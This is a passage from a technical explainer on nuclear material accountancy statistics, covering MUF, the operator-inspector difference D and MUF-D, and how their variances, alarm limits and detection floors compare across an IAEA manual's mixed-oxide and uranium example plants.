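For the plant in the table, that is 1000 + 500 − 800 − 600 = 100, whatever the operator has written down.

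The IAEA now calls this quantity the inspector's estimate of MUF, or IMUF. According to the IAEA glossary, IMUF is algebraically equal to MUF-D, and evaluators calculate it for plants that handle material in bulk. *IAEA Safeguards and GUM-based Measurement Uncertainty Estimation* (2014) described a review of the error methods from the 1970s and 1980s that evaluators still used at the time.

### Material the inspector doesn't measure

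MUF-D recovers the full 100 units only if the inspector checks every stratum that contains a false figure. For a stratum the inspector did not measure, evaluators use the operator's amount. In the third row, if the inspector had measured the ending inventory but not the shipments, D would be −30 and MUF-D would be 80.

An operator can exploit this by falsifying a figure that inspectors don't verify. Suppose the operator takes 100 units and records them as discarded waste. Shipments and waste then total 900, the true ending inventory is 600, and MUF is 1000 + 500 − 900 − 600 = 0. If no inspector verifies the waste, D and MUF-D are also zero. The glossary uses the term "MUF tuners" for unverified discards, losses and corrections that an operator could use in this way.

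MUF-D also misses material that disappears before the inspector can check it. If someone takes 100 units before the inspector verifies the beginning inventory, and the operator books the remaining 900, every later figure can be true and the balance will close. The manual therefore limits its result to material available for inspection. It also recommends other comparisons, such as between what a shipper reports sending and what the plant reports receiving.

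### A faulty scale and a theft

If D is −20, the operator's figures differ from the inspector's by 20 units in the direction that would hide a loss. D alone does not show whether there is a loss. The table gives four ways the example plant could have a D of −20. In all of them, the plant starts with 1000 units and receives 500, and both parties measure the ending inventory correctly.

| What happened | True shipments | Operator's figure | Inspector's figure | True ending inventory | MUF | D | MUF-D |
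|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's scale reads 20 too high | 800 | 820 | 800 | 700 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Someone steals 20 units and overstates shipments | 780 | 800 | 780 | 700 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| The operator's scale reads 20 too high, and someone steals 20 units from the store | 800 | 820 | 800 | 680 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| The inspector's scale reads 20 too low | 800 | 800 | 780 | 700 | 0 | −20 | 20 |

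In the first case, the faulty scale produces an apparent gain of 20 units in the books. D contains the same error, so the two cancel and MUF-D is zero. In the second case, the books balance but the inspector's figures do not, and MUF-D equals the stolen amount. An inspector who looked only at D could not tell the faulty scale from the theft.

The third case produces the same MUF and D as the second, although nobody has falsified a record. A thief who noticed that the books kept showing gains could take 20 units and let the scale's error cover the loss. An inspector can tell from MUF-D that the material is missing, but not whether the false figure was deliberate.

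Nothing is missing in the fourth case, but MUF-D is still 20 because it replaces the operator's errors with the inspector's. According to the manual, this substitution is worthwhile because inspectors can evaluate and control their own systematic errors better than the operator's. But inspectors must still allow for their own errors before concluding that a MUF-D of 20 reflects a real loss.

Material can also be lost without being diverted. If 20 units settle in a ventilation duct and both parties measure everything else correctly, MUF is 20, D is zero and MUF-D is 20. The calculated standard deviation covers only measurement errors, so the deposit does not change it, and a large enough deposit will look like a significant loss.

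Inspectors can estimate how much material is stuck in the equipment and allow for it. The manual also mentions two ways to set a tolerable level of such losses. Analysts can list the possible causes, give each a plausible range and combine them, or they can look at past balances from similar plants that they consider well run. Both are hard to do objectively, and the manual offers no simple solution. According to the manual, deciding whether a loss is larger than measurement error can explain is easier than deciding whether the loss is a diversion.

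### What happens in the next period

MUF-D covers one balance period at a time. Suppose the operator took 100 units last year and recorded an ending inventory of 700 units instead of the actual 600. The plant therefore starts this year with 700 units on paper but 600 in reality. During the year it receives 500 units and ships 800, and nobody takes anything more, leaving 300 units actually in the plant.

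If the operator continues the falsification and books an ending inventory of 400, MUF is zero. The beginning inventory contributes +100 to D and the ending inventory contributes −100, so D is also zero. If the operator instead books the true 300, the old loss appears in the accounts and MUF is 100, but D is then +100, so MUF-D is still zero. Zero is the correct result, since nothing disappeared this year, but an inspector who missed the loss last year will not find it in this year's MUF-D.

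Adding up the MUF-D values for successive periods helps detect losses that build up slowly. If someone takes 2 units in each of ten periods, each MUF-D averages 2 and their sum averages 20. In *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, analysts at Los Alamos National Laboratory developed the theory of sequences of MUF-D values for an operator who falsifies figures over a long time. They found that methods for analysing a series of MUF values can often be adapted to MUF-D.

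### The variance of MUF-D

With real instruments, MUF-D scatters around the true loss. To find out how widely, the inspector needs a slightly fuller error model than the one for D. The operator and the inspector may share some systematic errors, such as those from sampling the powder in the same way. With c for the shared systematic error, the two measurements of drum j are:

Operator: Oⱼ = μⱼ + c + a + eⱼ

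Inspector: Iⱼ = μⱼ + c + b + fⱼ

As before, μ is the true content, a and b are each party's own systematic errors, and e and f are their random errors. Take one stratum of N drums, of which the inspector measures n, and suppose that the operator is honest. The stratum contributes these errors:

Error in MUF = N × (c + a) + sum of e over all N drums

Error in D = N × (a − b) + (N / n) × sum of (e − f) over the n sampled drums

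Subtracting the second line from the first gives the error in MUF-D:

N × (c + b) + (sum of e over all N drums − (N / n) × sum of e over the n sampled drums) + (N / n) × sum of f over the n sampled drums

The operator's own systematic error, a, shifts every booked figure by the same amount, so the inspector sees its full effect in the sample, and subtracting D removes it from the total. The shared error, c, cancels in D, so it remains in MUF minus D.

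The operator's random errors cancel only in part, because the inspector learns nothing about the errors on unsampled drums. The part that remains has a variance of N × (N/n − 1) × σₑ², where σₑ² is the variance of e. If the inspector measures every drum, n equals N and this variance is zero. All the operator's errors then cancel except the shared one, and MUF-D is the inspector's own material balance.

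Inspectors can get the variance of MUF-D without going through all these terms. For any two quantities, the variance of the difference is:

V(MUF-D) = V(MUF) + V(D) − 2 × cov(MUF, D)

The covariance measures what MUF and D have in common. The operator's own systematic errors are the same in both. The operator's random errors enter D only for the sampled drums, but D scales them up by N/n, so they add as much to the covariance as they do to the variance of MUF. Only the shared systematic errors add nothing, because they are not in D. If V₀ is the variance that the shared errors contribute to MUF, the covariance is V(MUF) − V₀. Substituting this gives the manual's key formula:

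V(MUF-D) = V(D) − V(MUF) + 2V₀

The formula subtracts the variance of MUF because MUF and D share many of the operator's errors, and much of their effect cancels in MUF-D. V₀ appears twice because the errors common to the operator and inspector are in MUF but not in D. The first V₀ offsets the subtraction of their variance, which D never contained, and the second adds that variance because these errors remain in MUF-D.

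The formula assumes that the inspector samples every stratum. If the inspector measures nothing in a stratum, none of the operator's errors there cancel, so their full variance has to be added.

In the earlier stratum of 100 drums, D has a variance of 160 kg² when the inspector measures five drums. The operator's errors contribute 25.5 kg² to the variance of MUF, and there are no shared errors. The stratum's contribution to MUF-D therefore has a variance of 134.5 kg² and a standard deviation of 11.6 kg. If the inspector measures all 100 drums, the variance of D is 55.5 kg², so the contribution to MUF-D has a variance of 30 kg² and a standard deviation of 5.5 kg. The inspector's systematic error accounts for 25 kg² of that variance and the random errors for 5 kg².

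### The manual's two plants

The manual applies the formula to its mixed-oxide plant and its low-enriched uranium plant. The test is for losses only and has a false alarm probability of 5 percent, so the alarm limits are 1.645 standard deviations above zero.

| | Mixed-oxide plant (plutonium) | Low-enriched uranium plant (uranium) |
|---|---|---|
| V(D) | 27.30 kg² | 85,993 kg² |
| V(MUF) | 10.73 kg² | 45,010 kg² |
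| V₀ | 2.23 kg² | 0 |
| V(MUF-D) | 21.04 kg² | 40,983 kg² |
| Standard deviation of MUF-D | 4.59 kg | 202 kg |
| Alarm limit | 7.55 kg | 333 kg |

For the mixed-oxide plant, the calculation is 27.30 − 10.73 + 2 × 2.23, which gives 21.04 with unrounded inputs. Almost all of V₀ comes from one stratum, the 1,485 kg of plutonium in the plant's main output. The manual assumes that both parties sample this material in the same way and share a systematic error of 0.1 percent. This error is about 1.5 kg of plutonium, which gives 2.2 kg² when squared.

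An inspector who treated MUF and D as independent would add their variances and get 38.03 kg². The alarm limit would then be 10.1 kg instead of 7.55 kg. At the uranium plant, the same mistake would raise the limit from 333 to 595 kg. The higher limits would make real losses harder to detect at both plants.

MUF-D gives an estimate that does not depend on the operator's honesty, but at the mixed-oxide plant it is less accurate than MUF, which has a standard deviation of 3.28 kg. The inspector's own systematic errors make up about 76 percent of the variance of MUF-D, and they are larger than the operator's errors they replace.

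At the uranium plant, MUF-D is slightly more accurate than MUF, which has a standard deviation of 212 kg. The operator measures everything and the inspector only a sample, but the inspector's systematic errors are smaller. They contribute about 25,400 kg² to the variance of MUF-D, whereas the operator's contribute 41,300 kg² to the variance of MUF. This is partly because the inspector spreads the samples over four laboratories. With a single laboratory, the standard deviation of MUF-D would be 242 kg and the alarm limit 397 kg.

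V₀ is zero at the uranium plant, even though both parties use the same sampling technique, because the manual assumes no systematic sampling error in its figures for this plant. Any such error would add to the variance of MUF-D and raise the alarm limit. An inspector who wrongly left out this or any other shared error would underestimate the uncertainty.

The inspector can do the same calculation for uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for a weapon. The uranium plant's MUF-D has a variance of 33.68 kg² and an alarm limit of 9.55 kg of uranium-235. Both figures include the errors in measuring enrichment and the amount of uranium.

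### Reading a result

Suppose the mixed-oxide plant reports a MUF of 4.21 kg and the inspector finds a D of −3.62 kg. Both are in the suspicious direction, but neither is large compared with its own standard deviation. Together they give a MUF-D of 7.83 kg, which triggers an alarm because it is just above the limit of 7.55 kg. This example does not show whether one combined test generally does better than separate tests.

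The manual recommends also calculating a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. For a MUF-D of 7.83 kg, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.3 to 15.4 kg. So the inspector has evidence that some plutonium is missing, but cannot tell whether the amount is a few hundred grams or nearly twice the goal amount of 8 kg.

In a clearer example from the uranium plant, MUF is 21.2 kg of uranium-235 and D is −11.4 kg, so MUF-D is 32.6 kg. The 95 percent interval runs from 21.2 to 44.0 kg, well above zero and well below the goal amount of 75 kg. The inspector would have to look for the cause of a real loss, but could be fairly confident that it was smaller than the amount the inspection was designed to detect.

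### More scatter when the figures are false

The average of MUF-D is the same however the operator divides a loss between open and concealed amounts. Its scatter can change, because when the inspector measures only a sample, uneven falsification makes D, and therefore MUF-D, scatter more widely.

The manual allows for this roughly by multiplying the random variance of D by a factor that grows with the concealed amount, up to a maximum of four. For 5 kg hidden by small falsifications at the mixed-oxide plant, the factor is about two, which raises the standard deviation of MUF-D from 4.59 to 4.94 kg. The increase is small because systematic errors dominate at this plant, and falsification does not change them.

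In two examples from the uranium plant, 900 kg of uranium is missing and the false alarm probability is 5 percent. The MUF-D test detects the loss with a probability of 89 percent if the operator conceals 100 kg and leaves 800 kg in the accounts, but 84 percent if the operator conceals 400 kg and leaves 500 kg. The average MUF-D is 900 kg in both cases, so the difference in detection probability comes entirely from the extra scatter.

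The manual presents its rule as an assumption that further work could improve. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987), also from Los Alamos, reports that falsification can increase the scatter and, under some conditions, also make the distributions of D and MUF-D depart markedly from the normal bell curve. Planners who assume a normal distribution and use the standard deviation for unfalsified data can then greatly overestimate the chance of detection.

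In the earlier store of 200 cans, eight of them empty, MUF-D values cluster around multiples of 4 kg instead of forming a single bell curve around 8 kg, if the rest of the balance is exact. The random selection of cans alone contributes a standard deviation of 4.8 kg, compared with about 1.8 kg from the measurement errors in D.

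## Is one combined test better than separate tests of D and MUF?

An inspector who has calculated D and MUF can test them separately or combine them. With separate tests, the inspector tests D first and, if it is not significant, accepts the operator's figures and tests MUF. A thief escapes detection only if neither test raises an alarm. With a combined test, the inspector subtracts D from MUF and tests only the result.

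The two procedures can give different results. In the earlier example from the mixed-oxide plant, a MUF of 4.21 kg and a D of −3.62 kg together triggered the MUF-D alarm. When tested separately at the same false alarm probability of 5 percent, both passed, because the limits were 5.4 kg for MUF and −8.6 kg for D.

A combined test has an advantage when the operator splits the loss. Suppose the operator takes 6.5 kg from this plant, hides 5 kg with small falsifications and leaves 1.5 kg to show up in MUF. At a false alarm probability of 2.5 percent, the IAEA manual gives D a 17 percent chance of detecting the 5 kg, and MUF has a 7 percent chance of detecting the 1.5 kg. MUF-D detects the theft 31 percent of the time, compared with at most 24 percent for D and MUF used together at these thresholds, which would also produce about twice as many false alarms.

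### Sharing out the false alarms

An inspector who uses two tests has to divide the permitted false alarm probability between them. If the tests were independent, a false alarm probability of 2.53 percent for each would give a total of 5 percent. But D and MUF are correlated because both contain the operator's measurement errors. Their correlation coefficient is 0.50 at the mixed-oxide plant and 0.72 at the low-enriched uranium plant.

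If an honest operator's scale reads 20 units too high on shipments, both MUF and D fall by 20. This moves D towards its alarm threshold, which is below zero, and MUF away from its threshold, which is above zero. An honest plant therefore rarely fails both tests, and the total false alarm probability is almost exactly the sum of the two tests' probabilities. With 2.53 percent for each test, the total is 5.06 percent, so ignoring the correlation makes little difference here.

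Ignoring the correlation between D and MUF causes a larger error when calculating the chance of missing a theft. In one of the manual's plans for the uranium plant, an operator takes 1,500 kg, hides half with falsified measurements and leaves the other half to appear in MUF. Multiplying the chances that D and MUF each pass gives a 2.9 percent chance of missing the theft. The correct figure, allowing for the correlation, is 1.0 percent.

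The inspector can also split the false alarms unequally between the two tests. Avenhaus and Rainer Beedgen, a researcher at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, looked for the split that minimizes the operator's chance of escaping detection when the operator divides the loss in the way that suits him best. The manual's values, taken from their chart, are 3.5 percent for D and 2.1 percent for MUF at the uranium plant, and 1.8 and 0.9 percent at the mixed-oxide plant. These values produce slightly too many false alarms. The manual's tables give totals of 5.6 percent instead of 5 at the uranium plant, and 2.7 percent instead of 2.5 at the mixed-oxide plant.

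Beedgen points out in a doctoral thesis, *Statistische Untersuchungen zur optimalen Datenauswertungsprozedur in der internationalen Spaltstoffflußkontrolle*, that the best shares do not depend on how much is missing. An inspector can therefore set both thresholds without assuming the size of the theft.

### Why MUF-D gives the best guarantee

Suppose an operator takes an amount M, leaves M₁ unaccounted for and hides the rest, M₂, with small falsifications. On average, MUF equals M₁ and D equals −M₂, so MUF-D equals M₁ + M₂ = M, however the operator splits the amount.

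If the inspector knew the split, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would give the best test. With normally distributed errors, the likelihood ratio depends only on a weighted sum of MUF and −D, with weights proportional to:

Weight of MUF: M₁ × V(D) + M₂ × cov(MUF, D)

Weight of −D: M₁ × cov(MUF, D) + M₂ × V(MUF)

The best test is MUF-D when the two weights are equal. The covariance is V(MUF) − V₀, where V₀ is the variance from systematic errors that the operator and the inspector share. Setting the weights equal then gives:

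M₁ / M = V₀ / V(MUF-D)

At the mixed-oxide plant this is 2.23 / 21.04, or about 11 percent. At that ratio, an operator who takes 8 kg would leave 0.85 kg in the accounts and hide 7.15 kg. At the uranium plant V₀ is zero, so MUF-D is the best test when the operator hides the whole loss.

MUF helps to detect even a completely hidden loss, because it contains the operator's errors that would otherwise obscure the falsification in D.

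The case for MUF-D now takes three steps, here with 8 kg missing from the mixed-oxide plant and a false alarm probability of 2.5 percent:

1. MUF-D has the same average and the same scatter for every split, so it always detects the loss with a probability of 41 percent.
2. If the operator leaves 11 percent in the accounts and hides the rest, no test with the same false alarm probability can do better than 41 percent.
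3. Every other test therefore has at least one split at which it detects the loss with a probability of 41 percent or less.

This is a saddle point, with a guaranteed detection probability of 41 percent. Beedgen proves this for plants where the two parties share no systematic errors.

The proof assumes that errors are normally distributed and that falsification does not change the variance of D. The second assumption fails if the operator falsifies only some of the items. In one of Beedgen's examples, hiding 25 kg raises the variance of D from 41 to 102 kg². The detection probability of MUF-D is then no longer constant, but Beedgen finds that the overall comparison between the tests changes little.

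### Comparing the tests at two plants

The table shows the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg at the mixed-oxide plant. The probabilities account for the extra scatter that the IAEA manual assumes when the operator falsifies figures. The false alarm probability is 2.5 percent for each single test and 2.7 percent for the pair.

| Test | All 8 kg left in MUF | 4 kg left, 4 kg hidden | All 8 kg hidden |
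|---|---|---|---|
| MUF alone | 69% | 23% | 2.5% |
| D alone | 2.5% | 13% | 35% |
| D and MUF separately | 55% | 23% | 31% |
| MUF-D | 41% | 42% | 42% |

The separate tests do better than MUF-D if the operator hides nothing, but much worse if the operator splits the loss evenly. An operator who knows the inspector uses separate tests will choose a nearly even split.

A full inspection also tests individual items for large and medium defects, which gives the operator a third way to conceal part of the loss. The manual's method therefore searches for the division among all three that is hardest to detect.

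| Plant and loss | Tests used with the item tests | Division hardest to detect | Chance of missing the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, 1,500 kg | MUF-D | 1,050 kg in large and medium defects, 450 kg left in MUF | 0.07 |
| Uranium, 1,500 kg | D and MUF | 375 kg in large and medium defects, 750 kg in small ones, 375 kg left in MUF | At least 0.095 |
| Mixed oxide, 8 kg | MUF-D | All 8 kg left in MUF | 0.59 |
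| Mixed oxide, 8 kg | D and MUF | 4 kg in small defects, 4 kg left in MUF | At least 0.77 |

The figures for D and MUF are lower bounds because the manual tried only a coarse set of divisions, and a finer search could find one that is even harder to detect. The separate tests also did worse even though they had the advantage of a slightly higher false-alarm rate.

The choice of test hardly matters at the uranium plant, where the inspector detects the loss at least 90 percent of the time with either procedure in the cases tried. These figures are for a plan with about 40 accurate measurements, so they can't be compared with the figures for the larger sample on which the plant's 333 kg alarm limit is based. At the mixed-oxide plant, choosing the better test raises the worst-case detection probability from 23 to 41 percent.

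The item tests do not affect the result for MUF-D at the mixed-oxide plant. The manual assumes that they have a 20 percent probability of missing 8 kg, but leaving the whole loss in MUF is still safer for the operator than risking detection by these tests. That probability could rise to 34 percent before the operator would do better to put some of the loss into larger defects.

### When MUF-D does worse

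MUF-D has the highest guaranteed detection probability, but an inspector who is sure how the operator will act can achieve a higher one with another test. The IAEA manual's claim that MUF-D has been shown to have a higher detection probability in general than separate tests is too strong, as the manual's own mixed-oxide plant example shows.

If the operator leaves all 8 kg in the accounts, MUF alone detects the loss 69 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio test for this case, which uses MUF − 0.31 × D, detects it 80 percent of the time. Including D helps, even though the theft does not affect it here, because D carries information about the operator's errors. If the operator instead hid the whole loss by falsifying every item slightly, the same test would detect it only 14 percent of the time.

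According to Beedgen, a suitable pair of separate tests beats MUF-D at some splits if the parties share no systematic errors and the variance of D is more than twice the variance of MUF. MUF-D is then noisier than MUF, because the inspector's measurements add more error than they remove.

In one example, D has a standard deviation of 7.25 kg and MUF one of 2.89 kg, so the variance of D is more than six times that of MUF. For a loss of 5 kg and a false alarm probability of 5 percent, MUF-D has a detection probability of about 19 percent, however the operator divides the loss between MUF and falsified measurements. With Beedgen's thresholds, separate tests have a detection probability of about 35 percent if the operator leaves the whole loss in MUF, but only about 15 percent if the operator hides 3.6 kg by falsifying measurements and leaves 1.4 kg in MUF.

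At the uranium plant, with the larger sample, the variance of D is slightly less than twice that of MUF, so MUF-D is the better test even when the operator hides nothing. For 500 kg left in the accounts, MUF-D has a detection probability of 80 percent, compared with 76 percent for MUF alone, at a false alarm probability of 5 percent.

An inspector who worries most about open losses can pair MUF with MUF-D instead of with D. At the mixed-oxide plant these two are nearly independent, because MUF contains the operator's errors and MUF-D mostly the inspector's. With a false alarm probability of 1.25 percent for each test and no extra scatter, the pair detects 8 kg about 69 percent of the time if the operator hides nothing, 40 percent if the operator hides half and 32 percent if the operator hides everything. This pair protects better against open losses, but its guaranteed detection probability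 is about 32 percent instead of 41.

### A likelihood ratio test for an unknown split

The inspector can also estimate the split from the data. *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion* (Goldman and Beedgen, 1982), a collaboration between Los Alamos and Karlsruhe, compared a test that does this with separate tests of D and MUF.

The test uses two material balances with independent errors. On average, the inspector's balance equals the amount taken, and the operator's balance equals the amount taken minus the amount hidden. The test finds the non-negative values of these two amounts that make the observed balances most probable. It raises an alarm if these values fit the data much better than the assumption that nothing is missing.

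In their first example, both balances have a standard deviation of 1 kg. The operator's balance shows a loss of 1 kg and the inspector's a loss of 3 kg. Neither D nor MUF is significant on its own, so the separate tests raise no alarm. The likelihood ratio test does, because a theft of 3 kg with 2 kg hidden would explain both figures exactly.

In the second example, the operator's balance shows a loss of 3 kg and the inspector's a gain of 3 kg. The separate tests raise an alarm because the operator's MUF is three standard deviations above zero. The likelihood ratio test does not, because no combination of theft and concealment explains these balances better than an honest plant does. But two balances that disagree by 6 kg suggest that the operator's or the inspector's instruments are faulty, so an inspector would still want to investigate.

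The next table gives detection probabilities for a theft of 3 kg with the same measurement errors and a false alarm probability of 5 percent. The first two rows come from Goldman and Beedgen, whose comparison left out MUF-D. The MUF-D figure follows directly from their model, in which MUF-D is the inspector's balance.

| Test | Nothing hidden | 1 kg hidden | 2 kg hidden | 3 kg hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
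| D and MUF separately | 85% | 53% | 38% | 62% |
| Likelihood ratio | 99% | 94% | 88% | 85% |
| MUF-D | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The likelihood ratio test beats the separate tests in every column. It also beats MUF-D if the operator hides little of the theft, but MUF-D is better if the operator hides most of it. This agrees with the saddle-point argument, which shows that no test can guarantee more than 91 percent here.

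The gap between the likelihood ratio test and the separate tests narrows when the inspector measures less accurately. If the inspector's balance has four times the standard deviation of the operator's, the likelihood ratio test has only a 13 percent chance of detecting a fully hidden theft of 3 kg, and the separate tests have a 16 percent chance.

### Losses over several periods

An operator can also spread a theft over many balance periods, and the inspector again has to choose between one combined test and several separate ones. Suppose someone takes 2 kg from the mixed-oxide plant in each of ten periods. MUF-D has a standard deviation of 4.59 kg per period. If the errors are independent from one period to the next, the possible tests compare as follows, with a total false alarm probability of 5 percent for each:

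| Test | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| One period only | 11% |
| Ten separate tests, one per period | 15% |
| One test of the ten-period sum | 40% |

The sum does best because the loss grows tenfold while the sum's standard deviation grows only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. This advantage shrinks if systematic errors persist. If the same error recurred in every period, the standard deviation would also grow tenfold, and testing the sum would be no better than testing one period.

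Waiting for ten balances also gives the thief time to use the material. Near-real-time accountancy shortens the delay by closing balances more often and testing the results as they come in. In *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data*, Avenhaus and Leitner (1983) looked for the test with the highest overall detection probability over a sequence of periods. They found that the best test combines MUF and D with weights that depend on their variances, so MUF-D is no longer the best choice. Jaech had introduced this combination some years earlier as the Z-statistic.

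This is because false figures have to be consistent from one period to the next. Suppose the operator in the ten-period example hides the losses by overstating inventories. The first ending inventory has to be 2 kg too high, the second 4 kg and the tenth 20 kg, because each ending inventory is also the next period's beginning inventory. D for each period still averages only −2 kg, since most of the overstatement cancels between the beginning and the end. But the falsification in the inventories themselves keeps growing, which gives an inspector who compares them additional chances to detect it.

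A test with the highest overall detection probability is not necessarily the quickest to detect. Avenhaus and Leitner regard such a test as a benchmark for finding an acceptable compromise between detection probability and detection time.

Some sequential tests use MUF residuals, the differences between each new MUF and the value predicted from earlier ones. Avenhaus (1987), in *On the Effect of Systematic Errors in Near Real Time Accountancy*, shows that if the evaluator does not know the variance of the systematic errors, the average number of periods before such a test raises an alarm can tend towards infinity. A steady theft resembles a steady systematic error, so a method that predicts the error from earlier MUFs may also predict the theft.

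Several Los Alamos studies applied MUF-D to modern mixed-oxide plants. *International safeguards for a modern MOX (mixed-oxide) fuel fabrication facility* used the standard deviation of MUF-D to calculate detection probabilities for particular losses and allocations of inspection effort. *International safeguards for an automated MOX (mixed-oxide) fuel fabrication facility* concluded that inspectors could achieve many of the IAEA's goals, including timely detection of sudden and protracted losses. But it predicted lower detection probabilities for several kinds of falsification, because inspectors have limited resources and cannot easily verify the plutonium in large finished fuel assemblies. *International safeguards for a MOX facility* applied its theory of MUF-D sequences to a modern plant.

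### Finding the cause of an alarm

Detection probability aside, Beedgen argues that separate tests have a practical advantage because they show whether an alarm comes from the operator's declarations or from the material balance, which a MUF-D alarm does not. A MUF-D alarm can also put the inspector in an awkward position if the inspector has measured everything. The operator's balance may then show no loss while the inspector's shows a significant one, and someone has to decide whose figures to believe. Beedgen leaves the choice of procedure to political decision-makers, including the IAEA.

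Inspectors can avoid much of this problem by using MUF-D to decide whether to raise an alarm, and D and MUF to look for its cause. The IAEA manual similarly distinguishes principal tests from supplemental ones. The principal tests, which include either MUF-D or the pair of D and MUF, control the false alarm probability. Supplemental tests, such as a test of D for a single stratum, help to locate the cause of an alarm and to check the assumptions behind the principal tests. According to the manual, a few of these many supplemental tests will give positive results by chance.

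The IAEA's evaluators still calculate MUF-D, which they call IMUF. Recent research on combining tests, such as the 2023 study by Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, has instead paired D with item-by-item tests, which do not detect a loss that the operator leaves in MUF without falsifying measurements to hide it.

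## How much can be missing without being detected?

At the mixed-oxide plant in the IAEA manual, the test raises an alarm when MUF-D exceeds 7.55 kg of plutonium. If exactly 7.55 kg is missing, measurement errors push MUF-D below that limit half the time. The loss has to be well above the limit before an alarm becomes likely.

The detection floor is the smallest loss that a test detects with a stated probability, at a stated false alarm probability. It depends on σ, the standard deviation of MUF-D, which inspectors calculate from the variances of MUF and D.

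### The floor formula

If nothing is missing, MUF-D scatters around zero. The inspector sets the alarm limit at z_α × σ, where z_α is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error exceeds with probability α.

If an amount M is missing, MUF-D scatters around M instead. For the test to miss the loss with a probability of only β, M has to lie a further z_β × σ above the limit. Adding the two distances gives the floor:

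M = (z_α + z_β) × σ

For 5 percent false alarms and 95 percent detection, both z values are 1.645, and the smallest loss that meets both targets is 3.29 standard deviations. Burr and colleagues round this factor to 3.3 and use it to calculate the required standard deviation from a given loss. To detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium under these conditions, an inspector needs a standard deviation of at most 8 / 3.3, or about 2.4 kg.

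MUF-D at the mixed-oxide plant has a standard deviation of 4.59 kg, so the smallest missing amount the test can reliably detect is 15.1 kg, nearly twice the goal amount of 8 kg.

The detection probability follows an S-shaped curve as the missing amount increases. For the mixed-oxide plant, it starts at 5 percent, the false alarm probability, and rises slowly to 11 percent at 2 kg and 22 percent at 4 kg. It rises fastest near the alarm limit, where it passes 50 percent. It reaches 54 percent at 8 kg, 83 percent at 12 kg and 95 percent at 15.1 kg, then levels off just below 100 percent.

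The chance of detection falls gradually as losses get smaller, with no sharp cutoff at 15.1 kg. Someone who takes 4 kg once will probably go undetected. But if errors are independent from one balance period to the next, someone who takes 4 kg in each of four periods has a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one alarm, compared with 19 percent for an honest plant.

The floor also moves when the inspector chooses different probabilities:

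| False alarm probability | Detection probability | Floor in standard deviations | Mixed-oxide plant (plutonium) | Uranium plant (uranium-235) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 1.65 | 7.5 kg | 9.5 kg |
| 5% | 90% | 2.93 | 13.4 kg | 17.0 kg |
| 5% | 95% | 3.29 | 15.1 kg | 19.1 kg |
| 1% | 95% | 3.97 | 18.2 kg | 23.0 kg |
| 0.13% | 95% | 4.65 | 21.3 kg | 27.0 kg |

The last row corresponds to an alarm limit of three standard deviations. In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues give two to three standard deviations as the usual range for the limit on a material balance. At the mixed-oxide plant, that range gives a floor of 16.7 to 21.3 kg.

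An inspector can detect smaller missing amounts by accepting many more false alarms. To detect 8 kg at the mixed-oxide plant with a probability of 95 percent, the inspector would have to lower the alarm limit from 7.55 kg to 0.46 kg. An honest operator would then trigger an alarm 46 percent of the time.

These floors assume that MUF-D has the same scatter whether or not the operator falsifies figures. Under the manual's rule for the extra scatter from falsification, the 95 percent floor for a completely concealed loss rises from 15.1 to about 16.7 kg at the mixed-oxide plant, and from 19.1 to about 25 kg at the uranium plant.

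### Why the method works at one plant and fails at the other

The goal amount for uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium is 75 kg, almost four times the uranium plant's floor of 19.1 kg. The test would almost certainly detect a loss of 75 kg, and would detect a third of that more than 99 percent of the time if the operator left the loss in the accounts. At the mixed-oxide plant, the same test misses the goal amount nearly half the time.

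There are two reasons for the difference:

| | Mixed-oxide plant (plutonium) | Uranium plant (uranium-235) |
|---|---|---|
| Received in the period | 1,536 kg | 6,759 kg |
| Goal amount | 8 kg | 75 kg |
| Goal as a share of receipts | 0.52% | 1.11% |
| Standard deviation of MUF-D as a share of receipts | 0.30% | 0.09% |

The uranium inspector is looking for a larger fraction of the material and has smaller relative errors. The goal is larger because someone who stole low-enriched uranium would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

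The uranium plant would also fail to meet its goal if its measurements were less accurate. The IAEA standard of 0.3 percent would allow an error of 720 kg of uranium in its balance, compared with the calculated 212 kg. If the plant only just met the standard, the floor for a test of MUF alone would be about 2,370 kg, well above the manual's goal of 1,500 kg for this plant.

### Why more samples hardly help

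Measuring more containers reduces only the random errors, which account for about 13 percent of the variance of MUF-D at the mixed-oxide plant. Removing them entirely would lower the standard deviation of MUF-D from 4.59 to about 4.3 kg and the floor from 15.1 to about 14 kg.

This limit appears in the IAEA manual's plan for inspecting the plant. No sample size is large enough to give MUF-D an 80 percent chance of detecting 8 kg at a false alarm probability of 2.5 percent. Trial and error shows that the detection probability has to be below 50 percent, and even 45 percent takes 427 samples.

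The manual also calculates how well D alone would detect 5 kg hidden by small falsifications. The probability is 0.172 both with the plan for 427 samples and with another plan for 287 samples and 653 weighings. The exact match is partly luck. The second plan has a slightly higher alarm threshold, 10.2 kg instead of 9.9 kg, but its results also scatter more when the operator falsifies figures, so a few more of them exceed the threshold. According to the manual, the two results should be close in any case because systematic errors dominate.

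Spreading the same samples over more laboratories helps more. At the uranium plant, using four laboratories instead of one lowers the floor from about 795 to 666 kg of uranium. Errors common to every laboratory, such as those from a faulty reference standard they all use, don't shrink.

### What one result can rule out

In the earlier example from the mixed-oxide plant, a MUF of 4.212 kg and a D of −3.617 kg gave an estimated loss of 7.829 kg. The 90 percent confidence interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side:

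7.829 ± 1.645 × 4.586 = 0.28 to 15.37 kg

The interval is 15.1 kg wide, the same as the detection floor, because both equal 3.29 standard deviations. It is often too wide to distinguish a loss of 8 kg from no loss, since any MUF-D between 0.46 and 7.54 kg gives an interval that contains both zero and 8 kg. The inspector needs a MUF-D below 0.46 kg to rule out a loss of 8 kg, and an honest operator produces one only 54 percent of the time.

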